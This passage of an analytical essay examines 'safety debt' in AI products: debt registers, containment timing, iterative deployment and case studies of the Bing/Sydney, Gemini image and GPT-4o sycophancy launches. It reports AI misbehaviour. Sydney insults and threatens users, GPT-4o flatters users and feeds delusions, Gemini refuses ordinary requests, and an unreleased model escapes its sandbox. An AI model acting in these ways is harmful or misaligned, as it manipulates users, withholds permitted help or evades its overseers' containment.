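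These properties are less specific to AI than the list suggests. Attackers have always searched ordinary software for weaknesses, and a falling drone can injure a passer-by. Tukur and colleagues observe that many security concerns about AI also arise in conventional systems, and that AI often intensifies them. Three of the properties mostly make familiar problems larger and faster-moving. The need for new science comes closest to being a new kind of problem, because a company can't solve it within a quarter by hiring more people.

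### A debt card for an agent

Wallich and Douglas propose tracking all this in an AI safety debt register, made up of structured "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decisions. A safety claim is a property that must hold for a release to be acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. Safety engineers already use a similar but longer document, the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The drone team revised its safety case in every sprint.

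A hypothetical chatbot helps office workers with their documents. Its maker then connects it to customers' files and mailboxes so that it can delete documents and send messages by itself. The card below uses invented figures. It lists the claim, evidence and decision, and adds principal, interest and exposure.

| Entry | Chatbot | The same product as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | A mistaken output will not destroy or leak a customer's documents | Unchanged |
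| Evidence | It passed 2,000 test conversations; it has no access to files; customers read its advice before acting on it | The tests covered advice and never actions; the other two supports are gone |
| Gap | None known | No approval step before it deletes or sends; no tests of its actions |
| Principal | None | 15 working days |
| Interest | None | 2 more days for each tool that engineers connect before the approval step exists |
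| Exposure | Low | A 2% chance each month of a $500,000 loss |
| Decision | Release | Open |

The claim is worded the same in both columns and only the evidence differs, so someone who read only the list of claims would see nothing to worry about. The debt begins on the day the company releases the tools, so the principal is calculated as of that date. If engineers connect six more tools before they build the approval step, the repair takes 27 days, of which 12 are interest.

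A busy product manager could easily fill in the card wrongly by copying the true statement "passed 2,000 test conversations" into the second column. Wallich and Douglas say their framework assesses in advance how evidence degrades over time. A company could do that by listing on each card the events that would invalidate the evidence, such as a new model, a new tool or a new group of users. In this example, adding the tools would then have reopened the card automatically.

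A register also lets a company look at many gaps together. If five independent gaps each have a 2% monthly chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is nearly 10%. If all five depend on the same content filter, they are not independent, and a single filter failure could open them all at once. A team responsible for one feature cannot see these combined risks from its own card.

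### Whether the company can contain the gap

Companies often release a product with a known gap on the understanding that they will watch it closely and step in if something goes wrong. This works only under a condition:

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

Time to harm runs from the first faulty action until nobody can undo the damage. With the chatbot, much of that time passed while customers read its advice and acted on it. A customer told to delete the wrong folder might well notice the mistake first. The agent deletes the folder itself in under a second. If an alert reaches staff after 5 minutes and they need another 10 to cut off the agent's access, they stop it 15 minutes too late for the first customer, although they may still protect the next one.

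To satisfy the inequality, the company can speed up its alerts or slow the harm, and slowing the harm helps far more. If deleted files go to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, a 15-minute response is easily fast enough. Messages are harder, because no one can unsend an email. Holding each one in an outbox for 20 minutes works if the company responds in 15, but fails at night if the person on call takes two hours. The company therefore has to test the condition against its slowest plausible response, not its average one. A 20-minute delay also makes the agent more annoying to use than a rival's, so a company in a hurry to grow has an obvious reason to drop it.

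Actual response times are often much longer than these. OpenAI took about two days to notice the problem with its flattering update, so it couldn't have contained any harm that happened faster than that. One of the bugs in Anthropic's coding assistant lasted about two weeks. If no one monitors for a harm, there is no upper limit on how long it takes to detect, and the condition can't hold.

With these times on the card, the company has four possible decisions:

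- It can close the gap before release, which means waiting three working weeks for the approval step and the tests.
- It can contain the gap by releasing now with the 30-day bin and the outbox delay.
- It can accept the gap for a fixed period and name a person who must reopen the card on a set date.
- It can withhold the capability and ship an agent that reads files but can't delete or send anything.

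The drone team used two of these. It contained the collision problem with a rule against overlapping routes. For the boat, it withheld landings but allowed launches, and gave the drones a safe place to land on the river bank. Hoffman and Yeh's four responses to risk are similar, except that one of theirs is to do nothing. From outside, accepting a gap looks much like doing nothing, since the product ships unrepaired either way. The difference is that an accepted gap has a name and a date attached, and a company that keeps moving the date has in effect chosen to do nothing.

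### What researchers have counted

Most published work on debt in AI systems sorts it into kinds. The broadest such review is by Tukur and colleagues, who searched four databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and kept 60 studies from the 1,351 records they found. Two of the reviewers labelled the problems in those studies, and the team merged the 101 initial labels into 31 types of debt, which they grouped by cause. Data debt, such as unreliable or undocumented training data, appears in 27 of the studies. Glue code, written to join components that were never meant to work together, appears in 18, and inadequate testing in 17.

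Defect debt, the type closest to growth-first doctrine, consists of known bugs that a team puts off fixing, often because it is short of time or resources. Nine studies discuss it. The review links it to poor robustness and reliability, one of six safety hazards it lists. The others are poor explainability, lack of transparency, bias, attacks that manipulate a model's inputs or training data, and failure in situations unlike those the model was trained on. The review also lists 12 security vulnerabilities, including weak access controls, unchecked input data and late security patches.

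This research classifies debts but doesn't measure harm. The figure of 27 studies out of 60 shows how often researchers write about data debt, not how many products have it or how many people it has hurt. The review included only studies that discussed technical debt in AI, so it can't show how common such debt is. Tukur and colleagues call their mapping qualitative and describe the lack of standard measures of severity as a critical gap. Several of their "hazards" are qualities that make accidents more likely, whereas the drone project defined a hazard by its failure, effect and level of seriousness. One example was two drones colliding and falling on bystanders.

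The links themselves seem to need more checking. In the part that matches protective measures to debts, one entry still carries the drafting note "not sure double check". The review also deals mainly with earlier kinds of AI system and leaves language models and agents largely to future research. It is useful as a checklist of places where debt can go unnoticed, and it supports the claim that engineers recognise the problem, but it can't support a claim that fast-growing companies have more debt than slow ones.

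### Ethical debt

Ethical debt is a related but broader term. Petrozzino (2021), in *Who pays for ethical debt in AI?*, used it for the consequences of deploying AI without first looking for ethical concerns. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that developers and the organisations that deploy AI incur the debt, while marginalised communities bear it. Fiesler makes the same point in her article for the World Economic Forum. She adds that technical debt can result from too little testing, and ethical debt from not considering what harm a technology might do to society. In a 2022 talk, *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*, she quoted the chief executive of the video-call company Zoom: "The risks, the misuse, we never thought about that."

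Ethics debt and safety debt can occur separately. Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos (2021), in *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*, found ethics debt in 6 of the 21 studies they reviewed, and point out that a system can meet all its technical requirements and still have it. A program that ranks job applicants might be accurate, secure and well tested, but unfair to older women. That is ethics debt, and calling it safety debt would make "safety" cover every kind of wrong. An agent that deletes a customer's files has a safety gap that raises no particular question of fairness.

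Ethics debt and safety debt overlap when unfairness injures people. Fiesler mentions racial bias that outside researchers found in a medical risk prediction algorithm applied to around 200 million Americans. If such an algorithm underestimates how ill some patients are, they may miss treatment, which makes the bias a safety problem too. Bogner and colleagues add that ethics debt can be so deep in a system that minor changes to data or software usually won't remove it, so it may also be expensive to fix.

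### Four objections

Some people would reject the whole idea of safety debt because nobody can quantify the cost. The literature on technical debt gives them plenty of support, since Fowler thinks estimates of effort are poor and Sculley and colleagues found no strict measure. Wallich and Douglas say that their framework treats uncertainty better, and a card can hold a range where an account book would need a single sum. Suppose the monthly chance of the $500,000 loss is between 0.2% and 5%. The expected loss over a year is then between about $12,000 and $230,000, so a $40,000 repair would be wasteful at the low end and well worth the money at the high end. The company can't yet decide on the repair, but it knows to measure that probability before anything else. Using ranges therefore works for managing a product, but it can't show that debt is accumulating rapidly across frontier AI, because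 ranges this wide, added up over hundreds of gaps, could be consistent with either a rise or a fall in the total.

Another objection is that a defect nobody knew of is not a loan, since borrowing takes a decision. The two definitions differ on such defects. Dronology let a person with a hand-held controller take over a drone in flight. This feature had worked on numerous flights before a new operator took over with the throttle pushed fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Under Wallich and Douglas's definition, the fault would be safety debt from the start. Under Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's, it became debt only after the crash, when the team decided to rely on training its operators until it could build something more robust, because before then no one had decided to postpone anything.

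Their broader definition has a precedent in Fowler's inadvertent debt, and it makes sense for a register, which should include old gaps as soon as someone discovers them. But it is unfair as an accusation against growth-first companies, because a careful company that took its time would also have missed some defects. This objection goes too far only when it excuses companies that did not look. Fiesler calls it disingenuous to suggest that technologists can't foresee many of AI's harms, and looking for them can take little time. Before a public demonstration of the drones, six people spent about two and a half hours, or 15 person-hours in total, listing what might go wrong and came up with 66 hazards. They still missed one, the narrow take-off area, which they noticed when they visited the river.

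Wallich and Douglas say that some safety gaps may need new science, and they treat this as a reason why safety debt is hard to manage. One objection is that a gap isn't a debt if no amount of money can close it. The word is still defensible, because safety debt depends on the difference between the measures a product has and those it needs, and a company can reduce what the product needs by making it do less. If nobody knows how to make an agent safe with a customer's mailbox, the company can remove the agent's access to it. The product becomes less useful and the company may lose some customers, but it can bear those losses. The objection does show that principal and interest can't be calculated for such gaps, because no one can say how fast the cost of an undiscovered remedy is growing.

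The most practical complaint is that better tests matter more than better records. Filling in cards takes time that engineers could use to find faults. Wallich and Douglas present the register as a complement to existing ways of governing AI, and the agent's card shows what the register could add. Its 2,000 test conversations were genuine but no longer relevant, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed that. Without tests, though, the entries in a register are guesses. The drone team, which tracked its safety debt with some care, estimated 48 points of effort for testing over its three sprints and 42 for development. For a small company that has done little testing, the complaint is right, and the cards can wait until there is some evidence to put on them. The complaint becomes weaker as a product gains tools and versions and the people who ran the original tests move on.

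### A test for growth-first safety debt

None of these definitions alone can establish that growth-first doctrine left a debt in a particular product. Wallich and Douglas's covers too much, and Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's does not ask whether the gap lasted or grew. Combining them gives a test with four parts, all of which a case has to meet:

1. A safety claim lacked support when the company released the product.
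2. The company knew of the gap, or an ordinary check would have found it.
3. The company left the gap open for reasons of speed or market position.
4. The gap persisted while the cost of closing it, or the exposure, grew.

A safety claim can be true even when no evidence supports it. If a company never tested whether its agent would delete the wrong file, it had a gap in its evidence even if the agent never did so. An accident also does not prove that a claim lacked support, because good evidence can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

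An ordinary check is one a competent team would make at that stage without hindsight. One example is asking an agent to tidy a folder and seeing whether it deletes anything without permission, which takes minutes. Running 30 million conversations to rule out a very rare failure is not an ordinary check, although writing a few hundred conversations to provoke that failure may be. The drone that fell is a borderline case. The manufacturer had warned that the throttle should be fully down only when the drone was just above the ground, so someone might have thought to ask what would happen if an operator took over with the throttle in that position.

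A company's motive for leaving a safety gap open is the hardest part to establish, because the company holds most of the evidence. Signs that it put growth first would include a launch date moved earlier after a rival's announcement, or a refused request for more time. A company may also leave a gap open because the only available fix would make the product worse for its users, or because it honestly misjudged the risk. Growth-first doctrine didn't cause those decisions, even if they were bad ones.

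The drones' missing collision avoidance does not meet the growth requirement. The team knew about the problem and postponed the fix to keep the tests going, but the rule against overlapping routes kept exposure down. A product that is gaining users quickly meets the requirement almost too easily, because each new user adds exposure even if the defect stays the same. It therefore matters whether the exposure grew or the repair became harder. If only the exposure grew, the company was putting more and more people at risk, but could have fixed the defect at any time with the same amount of work. The company was in debt in Cunningham's sense if the repair itself came to require more work.

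## The case that releasing early makes AI safer

A product that gains users quickly exposes more people to its defects, but its maker also finds those defects sooner. Some people conclude that early release lowers safety debt, because a company that releases each version can fix gaps while they are still small. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive versions to the public and correcting them based on what it learns from their use.

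The idea grew out of OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, at first because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the worry was misplaced in retrospect but led the company to iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) explains the reasoning. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to practise for the jump is to treat today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so that lessons from one carry over to the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

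Hoffman and the technology journalist Greg Beato made the popular version of the case in *Superagency* (2025). In its introduction, which Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right*, they argue that experts and regulators can't design the future in detail, so society should learn and correct course as it goes. They doubt that pauses and prohibitions work, because rival companies and countries would have to agree on them, and agreement gets harder as the technology gets more powerful.

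### What the argument assumes

The best-supported premise is that laboratory tests miss some problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not caught. Staff paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of the model's work from start to finish before restoring limited access. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", the company wrote. The episode is good evidence for trying a model in real work before trusting it, but much weaker evidence for trying it on the public, since OpenAI found these failures through use by its own staff.

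Defenders also assume that small early failures do less harm than large late ones. Suppose a defect harms one user in 1,000 each month and only real use will reveal it. A company that releases to 10,000 people and repairs the defect within a month has harmed ten of them. If it waits and launches to 10 million, the same defect harms 10,000 in a month. The first release does less harm because it is smaller, and a later release of the same size would do equally little. The argument is also less applicable to grave harms, because a death is just as serious when it happens early.

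Another argument for early release is that society needs time to adapt. Altman writes that people have to contend with, understand and integrate each level of AI capability, and that this "requires time". In *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future*, a public conversation held by the Council on Foreign Relations in January 2025, Hoffman gave the example of the printing press, which was followed by nearly a century of religious war. This premise supports releasing a weak system before a strong one, but it equally supports leaving a decent interval between them, which a company racing its rivals is unlikely to do.

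Finally, withholding a useful product also harms people. Hoffman said he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average general practitioner, for under $5 an hour. Any suffering before it arrives, he said, "is all on us for not having created it as fast as possible". If such an assistant prevented 100 deaths a month and caused five, a month's delay would lead to 95 more deaths, but if those numbers were reversed, it would lead to 95 fewer. A company that hasn't tested its assistant doesn't know which case applies. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relays a similar objection from the debate over self-driving cars, that the same reasoning would let a company skip the trial of a new cancer drug because patients will die while it runs. He finds both this objection and the argument for early release compelling.

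All four premises depend on continuity from one model to the next. If the next model fails in new ways, the company will have learned less from years of fixing earlier models than it thinks. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but he disagreed strongly with several of them.

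### Learning is a different aim from growth

Companies that follow growth-first doctrine release early to win a market, while those that practise iterative deployment release early to learn. The launches may look the same from outside, and Hoffman has argued for both approaches. He is open about his interests. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, led the first round of investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, sat on OpenAI's board until early 2023, and co-founded Inflection AI. He says he invests in the technology because he believes in it, rather than believing in it because he has invested. That may well be true, but it can't show whether a given launch is meant to win a market or to learn.

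The number of users is a better guide to how much a company can learn from a release. If a defect appears once in 10,000 conversations, a company will very probably see it within 30,000, provided that someone recognises it. Releasing the product to 100 million people adds revenue but barely improves the chance of finding that defect. Wide release does help a company find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a small trial would probably miss. A company that wants to learn would therefore release to as few people as it needs to answer its question, and stop widening access when it finds something serious. This is consistent with Hoffman and Beato's case for iterative deployment, which they recommend partly because it makes changing pace easier.

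### How cars became safer

Hoffman's main historical example is the car. In *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he points to brakes, airbags, bumpers and seat belts, and says that innovation "actually leads to safety". At the Council on Foreign Relations he added that iterative deployment of cars "didn't mean no regulation". The government insisted on seat belts even though industry pushed back. He liked that regulators responded to what was happening on the roads instead of imagining everything that could go wrong.

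The response to road deaths was slow. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. According to WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, annual road deaths in the United States climbed until President Johnson signed two safety acts in September 1966, and the first federal vehicle standards took effect two years later. A remedy was already known by then, since Volvo had introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design.

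Airbags followed a similar course. General Motors sold some cars with them in the mid-1970s and then stopped, and federal law did not require them in all new cars until the late 1990s. In a 1983 case between car makers and the insurer State Farm, the US Supreme Court likened the industry's resistance to a war. Lawsuits, however, pushed car makers toward safer designs. After a head-on collision drove a steering column into a driver's head, an appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) that makers must take reasonable care to design for foreseeable crashes.

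Carmakers deserve much of the credit for the inventions, but less for putting them in every car. Even when cars had seat belts, many drivers didn't wear them until state laws required it. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* favours self-driving cars and criticises the old regulatory approach, but it still grants that bumpers, seat belts and back-up cameras reduced the number and severity of accidents. Carmakers also kept experimenting under regulation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents the American system as able to support both safety and innovation.

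Most harm a chatbot does is far harder to learn from than a car crash, which is sudden and which police and hospitals record. But a chatbot's operator can replace the version that everyone uses in a day, while a car sold without seat belts may stay on the road for 15 years. AI companies can therefore act quickly if they have evidence of harm, whereas car makers had plenty of evidence and were slow to act on it.

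### When release reduces debt

Finding a safety gap turns an unknown entry on a debt card into a known one, but the debt remains until the company fixes the gap. A release leaves a company with less safety debt than it would otherwise have had only if the harm appears soon and the company can see it. The harm must also be reversible, or the people hurt will stay hurt even after the company learns from it. And the company must act on what it learned before the next release, or the larger product will have the same gap.

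Fast detection matters more in a growing product than in a stable one. If a product starts with 10,000 users and doubles every month, the defect that harms one user in 1,000 each month will have harmed 10 × (2^*d* − 1) people after *d* months. That is 30 people if the company finds and repairs it after two months, and 40,950 if it takes 12. Growth-first doctrine can therefore undermine the case for iterative deployment even when the company intends to learn, because early failures stop being small before anyone notices them.

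Two kinds of harm show how differently the conditions can turn out.

| Condition | False answers that users report | Emotional dependence that users welcome |
|---|---|---|
| The company can see the harm | Often, when users know the right answer | Rarely, since long conversations and high ratings look like success |
| The harm appears soon | Within minutes or days | Over months, as other relationships weaken |
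| Someone can reverse it | Usually, if nobody has acted on the answer | Only in part, since an update can't restore a lost friendship |
| The company acts before the next release | Likely, because accuracy attracts customers | Doubtful, because the repair may reduce use |

Iterative deployment works fairly well for correcting false answers. A user who arrives at a closed museum after a chatbot said it would be open can report the mistake that afternoon. But users mostly report errors they can check. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 false answers, and users recognise 300 and report a tenth of those. The company hears about 30. The other 970 could include a wrong drug dose that a patient had no reason to doubt. A company that corrects only what users report will improve its answers about museum hours faster than its answers about medicines.

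Emotional dependence fails nearly every condition because the user is content. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night and gives up seeing friends may rate every conversation highly and renew the subscription. Liedtke (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* that Hoffman expects AI to help with loneliness because it is "infinitely patient". He may be right about many people, but a chatbot that comforts lonely people could produce the same usage figures as one that makes people lonelier, so the company couldn't tell which it had made by releasing the product to more people. To find out, it would have to ask users about the rest of their lives over several months and compare them with similar people, ideally chosen at random, who used the chatbot less.

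The company would also have to want the answer. In *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025), Hoffman said Inflection's original idea was a "trusted companion" with as much emotional intelligence as general intelligence. Attachment is close to what the company is selling with such a product, so a team that proposed weakening it would be proposing to make the product worse by the company's own measures.

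### Whether users have agreed to the test

Critics reply that iterative deployment makes users test subjects without their consent. People in a drug trial volunteer, learn the known risks and can expect someone to stop the trial if it goes badly, whereas someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday has agreed to terms of service they probably didn't read.

Goldman put a related point to Hoffman, that humanity gets to decide how much pain to take on. Hoffman answered that he had never seen humanity make that decision. He said people have a right to build a product and offer it, others have a right to adopt it, and "broadly, the market can choose". He acknowledged that cigarettes and opioids are "more challenging". Emotional dependence resembles those cases because the customer's repeated choice to use the product is part of the harm.

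His answer works best for a competent adult who knows roughly what a chatbot gets wrong. It is hard to reconcile with the premise that laboratory tests miss failures that real use reveals, since a company can't warn users about failures it hasn't discovered. The market also gives no choice to bystanders, such as someone whose private details another person's agent sends to a stranger. Defenders can fairly respond that patients who would benefit from a product didn't consent to its delay. But a company can address much of the objection to early release without a long delay by recruiting people who know they are testing something, monitoring them closely and paying for any harm. The company gives up some growth but still learns almost as much, unless the failure is very rare or slow to appear.

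### The argument in late 2026

Early release also raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought the company's 2025 statement subtly favoured releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger, and that he accused it of rewriting its own history. But OpenAI had also said it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. In April 2026 Altman went further, writing that the company would err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence came in. He called iterative deployment one safety strategy among several, and expected periods when developers would have to solve serious problems together before proceeding.

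One such period seemed to arrive that summer. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity ability and needed stronger safeguards. Later that month, Altman supported "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He also said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

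OpenAI still intends to learn by doing. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, it planned to build an automated AI researcher and iterate with it on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. It also called for common ways of reporting incidents, so that companies could learn from each other's failures. But the danger can now start during development, when a model can break out of its sandbox. A company that waits for public use to reveal the problem may already be too late.

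On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brundage had complained of the reverse. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They want shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, but this requires the coordination that Hoffman and Beato considered so hard.

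The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Both companies' measures target the most capable models. Users can become emotionally dependent on less capable models too, so a company could respect every limit on capability and still learn nothing about emotional dependence from releasing a model.

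## What companies knew before chatbot launches that went wrong

Eleven weeks before Microsoft launched Bing's new chatbot, a user in India described on the company's own support forum much the same fault that the public later saw. The company therefore had the information, although the people who decided on the launch may never have read it. In February 2023, after the chatbot had misbehaved in public, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that only public use could have revealed the fault.

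Three of the four parts of the test for growth-first safety debt apply at release: an unsupported safety claim, a gap that the company knew about or could have found with an ordinary check, and a motive of speed or market position. Bing's chatbot, Google's image generator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Character.AI and xAI's Grok all had launches or updates that went wrong. Most of these releases meet the first two parts fairly easily, and the dispute is nearly always about the motive.

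### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 under the code name Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a user there wrote that Sydney had become rude when she compared it to a robot. When she threatened to report it, it told her that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those American users received the following February. Semafor reported that another user in the trials wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", and that a customer service representative on a forum asked whether the problem involved Bing. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus found another complaint, dated December 5, and wrote in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that it fully anticipated what everyone else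 saw later.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week after the November complaint. Ten weeks later, on February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The documented harm was mostly insults, false answers and some badly unsettled users.

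Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment. About ten days after the launch, it limited users to five questions and answers per conversation and 50 per day. The limits did not change the model, but they kept most people from having the long conversations in which it misbehaved.

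Opinions differ on who knew what. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but the trial in India was a small early release of the kind that defenders of iterative deployment recommend, and it revealed the failure. Nobody with the power to act on the complaints seems to have connected them with the product. Microsoft says Sydney began on earlier models, so the fault may also have persisted through a change of model, and a fix made in 2022 might have had to be repeated.

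OpenAI gave Microsoft a more direct warning early in 2023. It cautioned against rushing GPT-4, then unreleased, into Bing without further training because the chatbot might give inaccurate or bizarre replies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that the company had spent time building a "safety harness" first but knew it "couldn't do all the alignment in the lab", in remarks carried in a news item by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency centre.

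Bing therefore meets the first two parts of the test. The unsupported safety claim was that the chatbot would stay civil in a long conversation. Microsoft (2023) described work before release to identify, measure and reduce potential harms, and the company said in a separate statement that a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4. Such a review covers many dangers, and it does not show that anyone had tested the chatbot in an hour-long argument. Reading the complaints on a company's own forum is an ordinary check.

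Microsoft chose not to spend time on further training, so it did leave a gap open in order to launch sooner. But the remedy it eventually used was a limit on the length of conversations, which its engineers put in place within days. Microsoft's figures suggest the limit affected most users little, since the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges. If the company had understood the problem in January, it could have launched on the same date with the limit already in place. Haste probably explains why nobody investigated the problem, but it can't explain why Microsoft launched without a remedy that took almost no time to add.

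### Google's image generator

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people at the beginning of February 2024. It switched the feature off about three weeks later, after users found that it drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, including Nazi German soldiers as people of colour, and refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff this was unacceptable and promised to relaunch the feature in the coming weeks. Google restored it at the end of August, about six months after withdrawing it, and at first only for paying subscribers.

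*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) is Google's own account, written by the senior vice president responsible. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for a football player, for example, would produce a range of people. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not say how much Google had done before the original launch. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter, telling an audience in San Francisco that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

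Insiders told The Verge that Gemini's images got past testing because Google rushed the release, and that the company had used an older image model to get the feature out faster, according to Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*. Android Authority relays a report that employees who tested an uncensored version before release found serious problems, including with the images it produced when asked for a rapist, and requested more time.

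If that report is right, the testers had found the opposite defect from the one the public saw. The raw model reproduced prejudices, and Google's correction for them was too blunt. Google then released the product with the side effects of that correction, and a hurried correction leaves little time to look for side effects. This is an inference from second-hand accounts, but it fits Raghavan's description of the tuning.

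Google has almost no defence on the second part of the test. Asking an image generator for a German soldier from 1943 takes a few seconds, and a team that had just tuned a model to vary people's ethnicity had an obvious reason to try it. The evidence for the third part comes from unnamed insiders, though Brin's admission makes their accounts easier to believe. The result is closer to what Fiesler calls ethical debt than to a safety gap, since the images were offensive and false but physically injured nobody.

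### GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That year it was starting to use its preparedness framework, a procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, found that OpenAI ran the tests in a single week because its leaders had already set the launch date. It invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of three unnamed sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

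OpenAI's reply deserves some weight because a member of its preparedness team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", while saying that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. That is a sensible arrangement because it lets a company keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result. The team also had to warn the advisers who review the results that they would have little time, and staff said afterwards that they should not repeat the process.

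This case has the clearest evidence of a launch date driving safety work, but no known defect resulted. Employees had expected the model to pass, and no catastrophe followed. There was some evidence behind the safety claim, though less than there should have been. The rushed week of testing also can't be blamed for the model's habit of flattery a year later, because even longer tests for biological weapons would not have caught it.

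That habit became excessive with the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led just one in 100,000 of them (a hypothetical rate) to make a bad decision, that would have been 5,000 people in under a week.

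OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within days of each other. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which sounds like a technical misjudgement in training. The longer explanation, published on May 2, described a decision about whether to launch. Some of the experts who try out each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and most users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the users' approval and launched, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

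The second post-mortem also shows that an ordinary check was available. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", its published rules for the model discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Yet none of the tests required before release measured flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails came before the April update, so the version that OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault.

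The harm done by the update itself is hard to estimate. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people posted online. The reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to someone who appeared to believe them. But the conversations ran from May 2023 to the summer of 2025, and the update was in use for less than a week of that period. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, over the objections of users who missed its warmth.

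Neither of OpenAI's post-mortems mentions a deadline or a competitor, so they don't show whether the company went without a test for flattery to gain speed or market position. Building one would have delayed the update, but OpenAI seems not to have considered it. The deciding factor was that users liked the product. A company following growth-first doctrine would give that reason, but so would one that sincerely believed user approval was the best measure of quality. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour like flattery, even when the figures look good.

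### Character.AI

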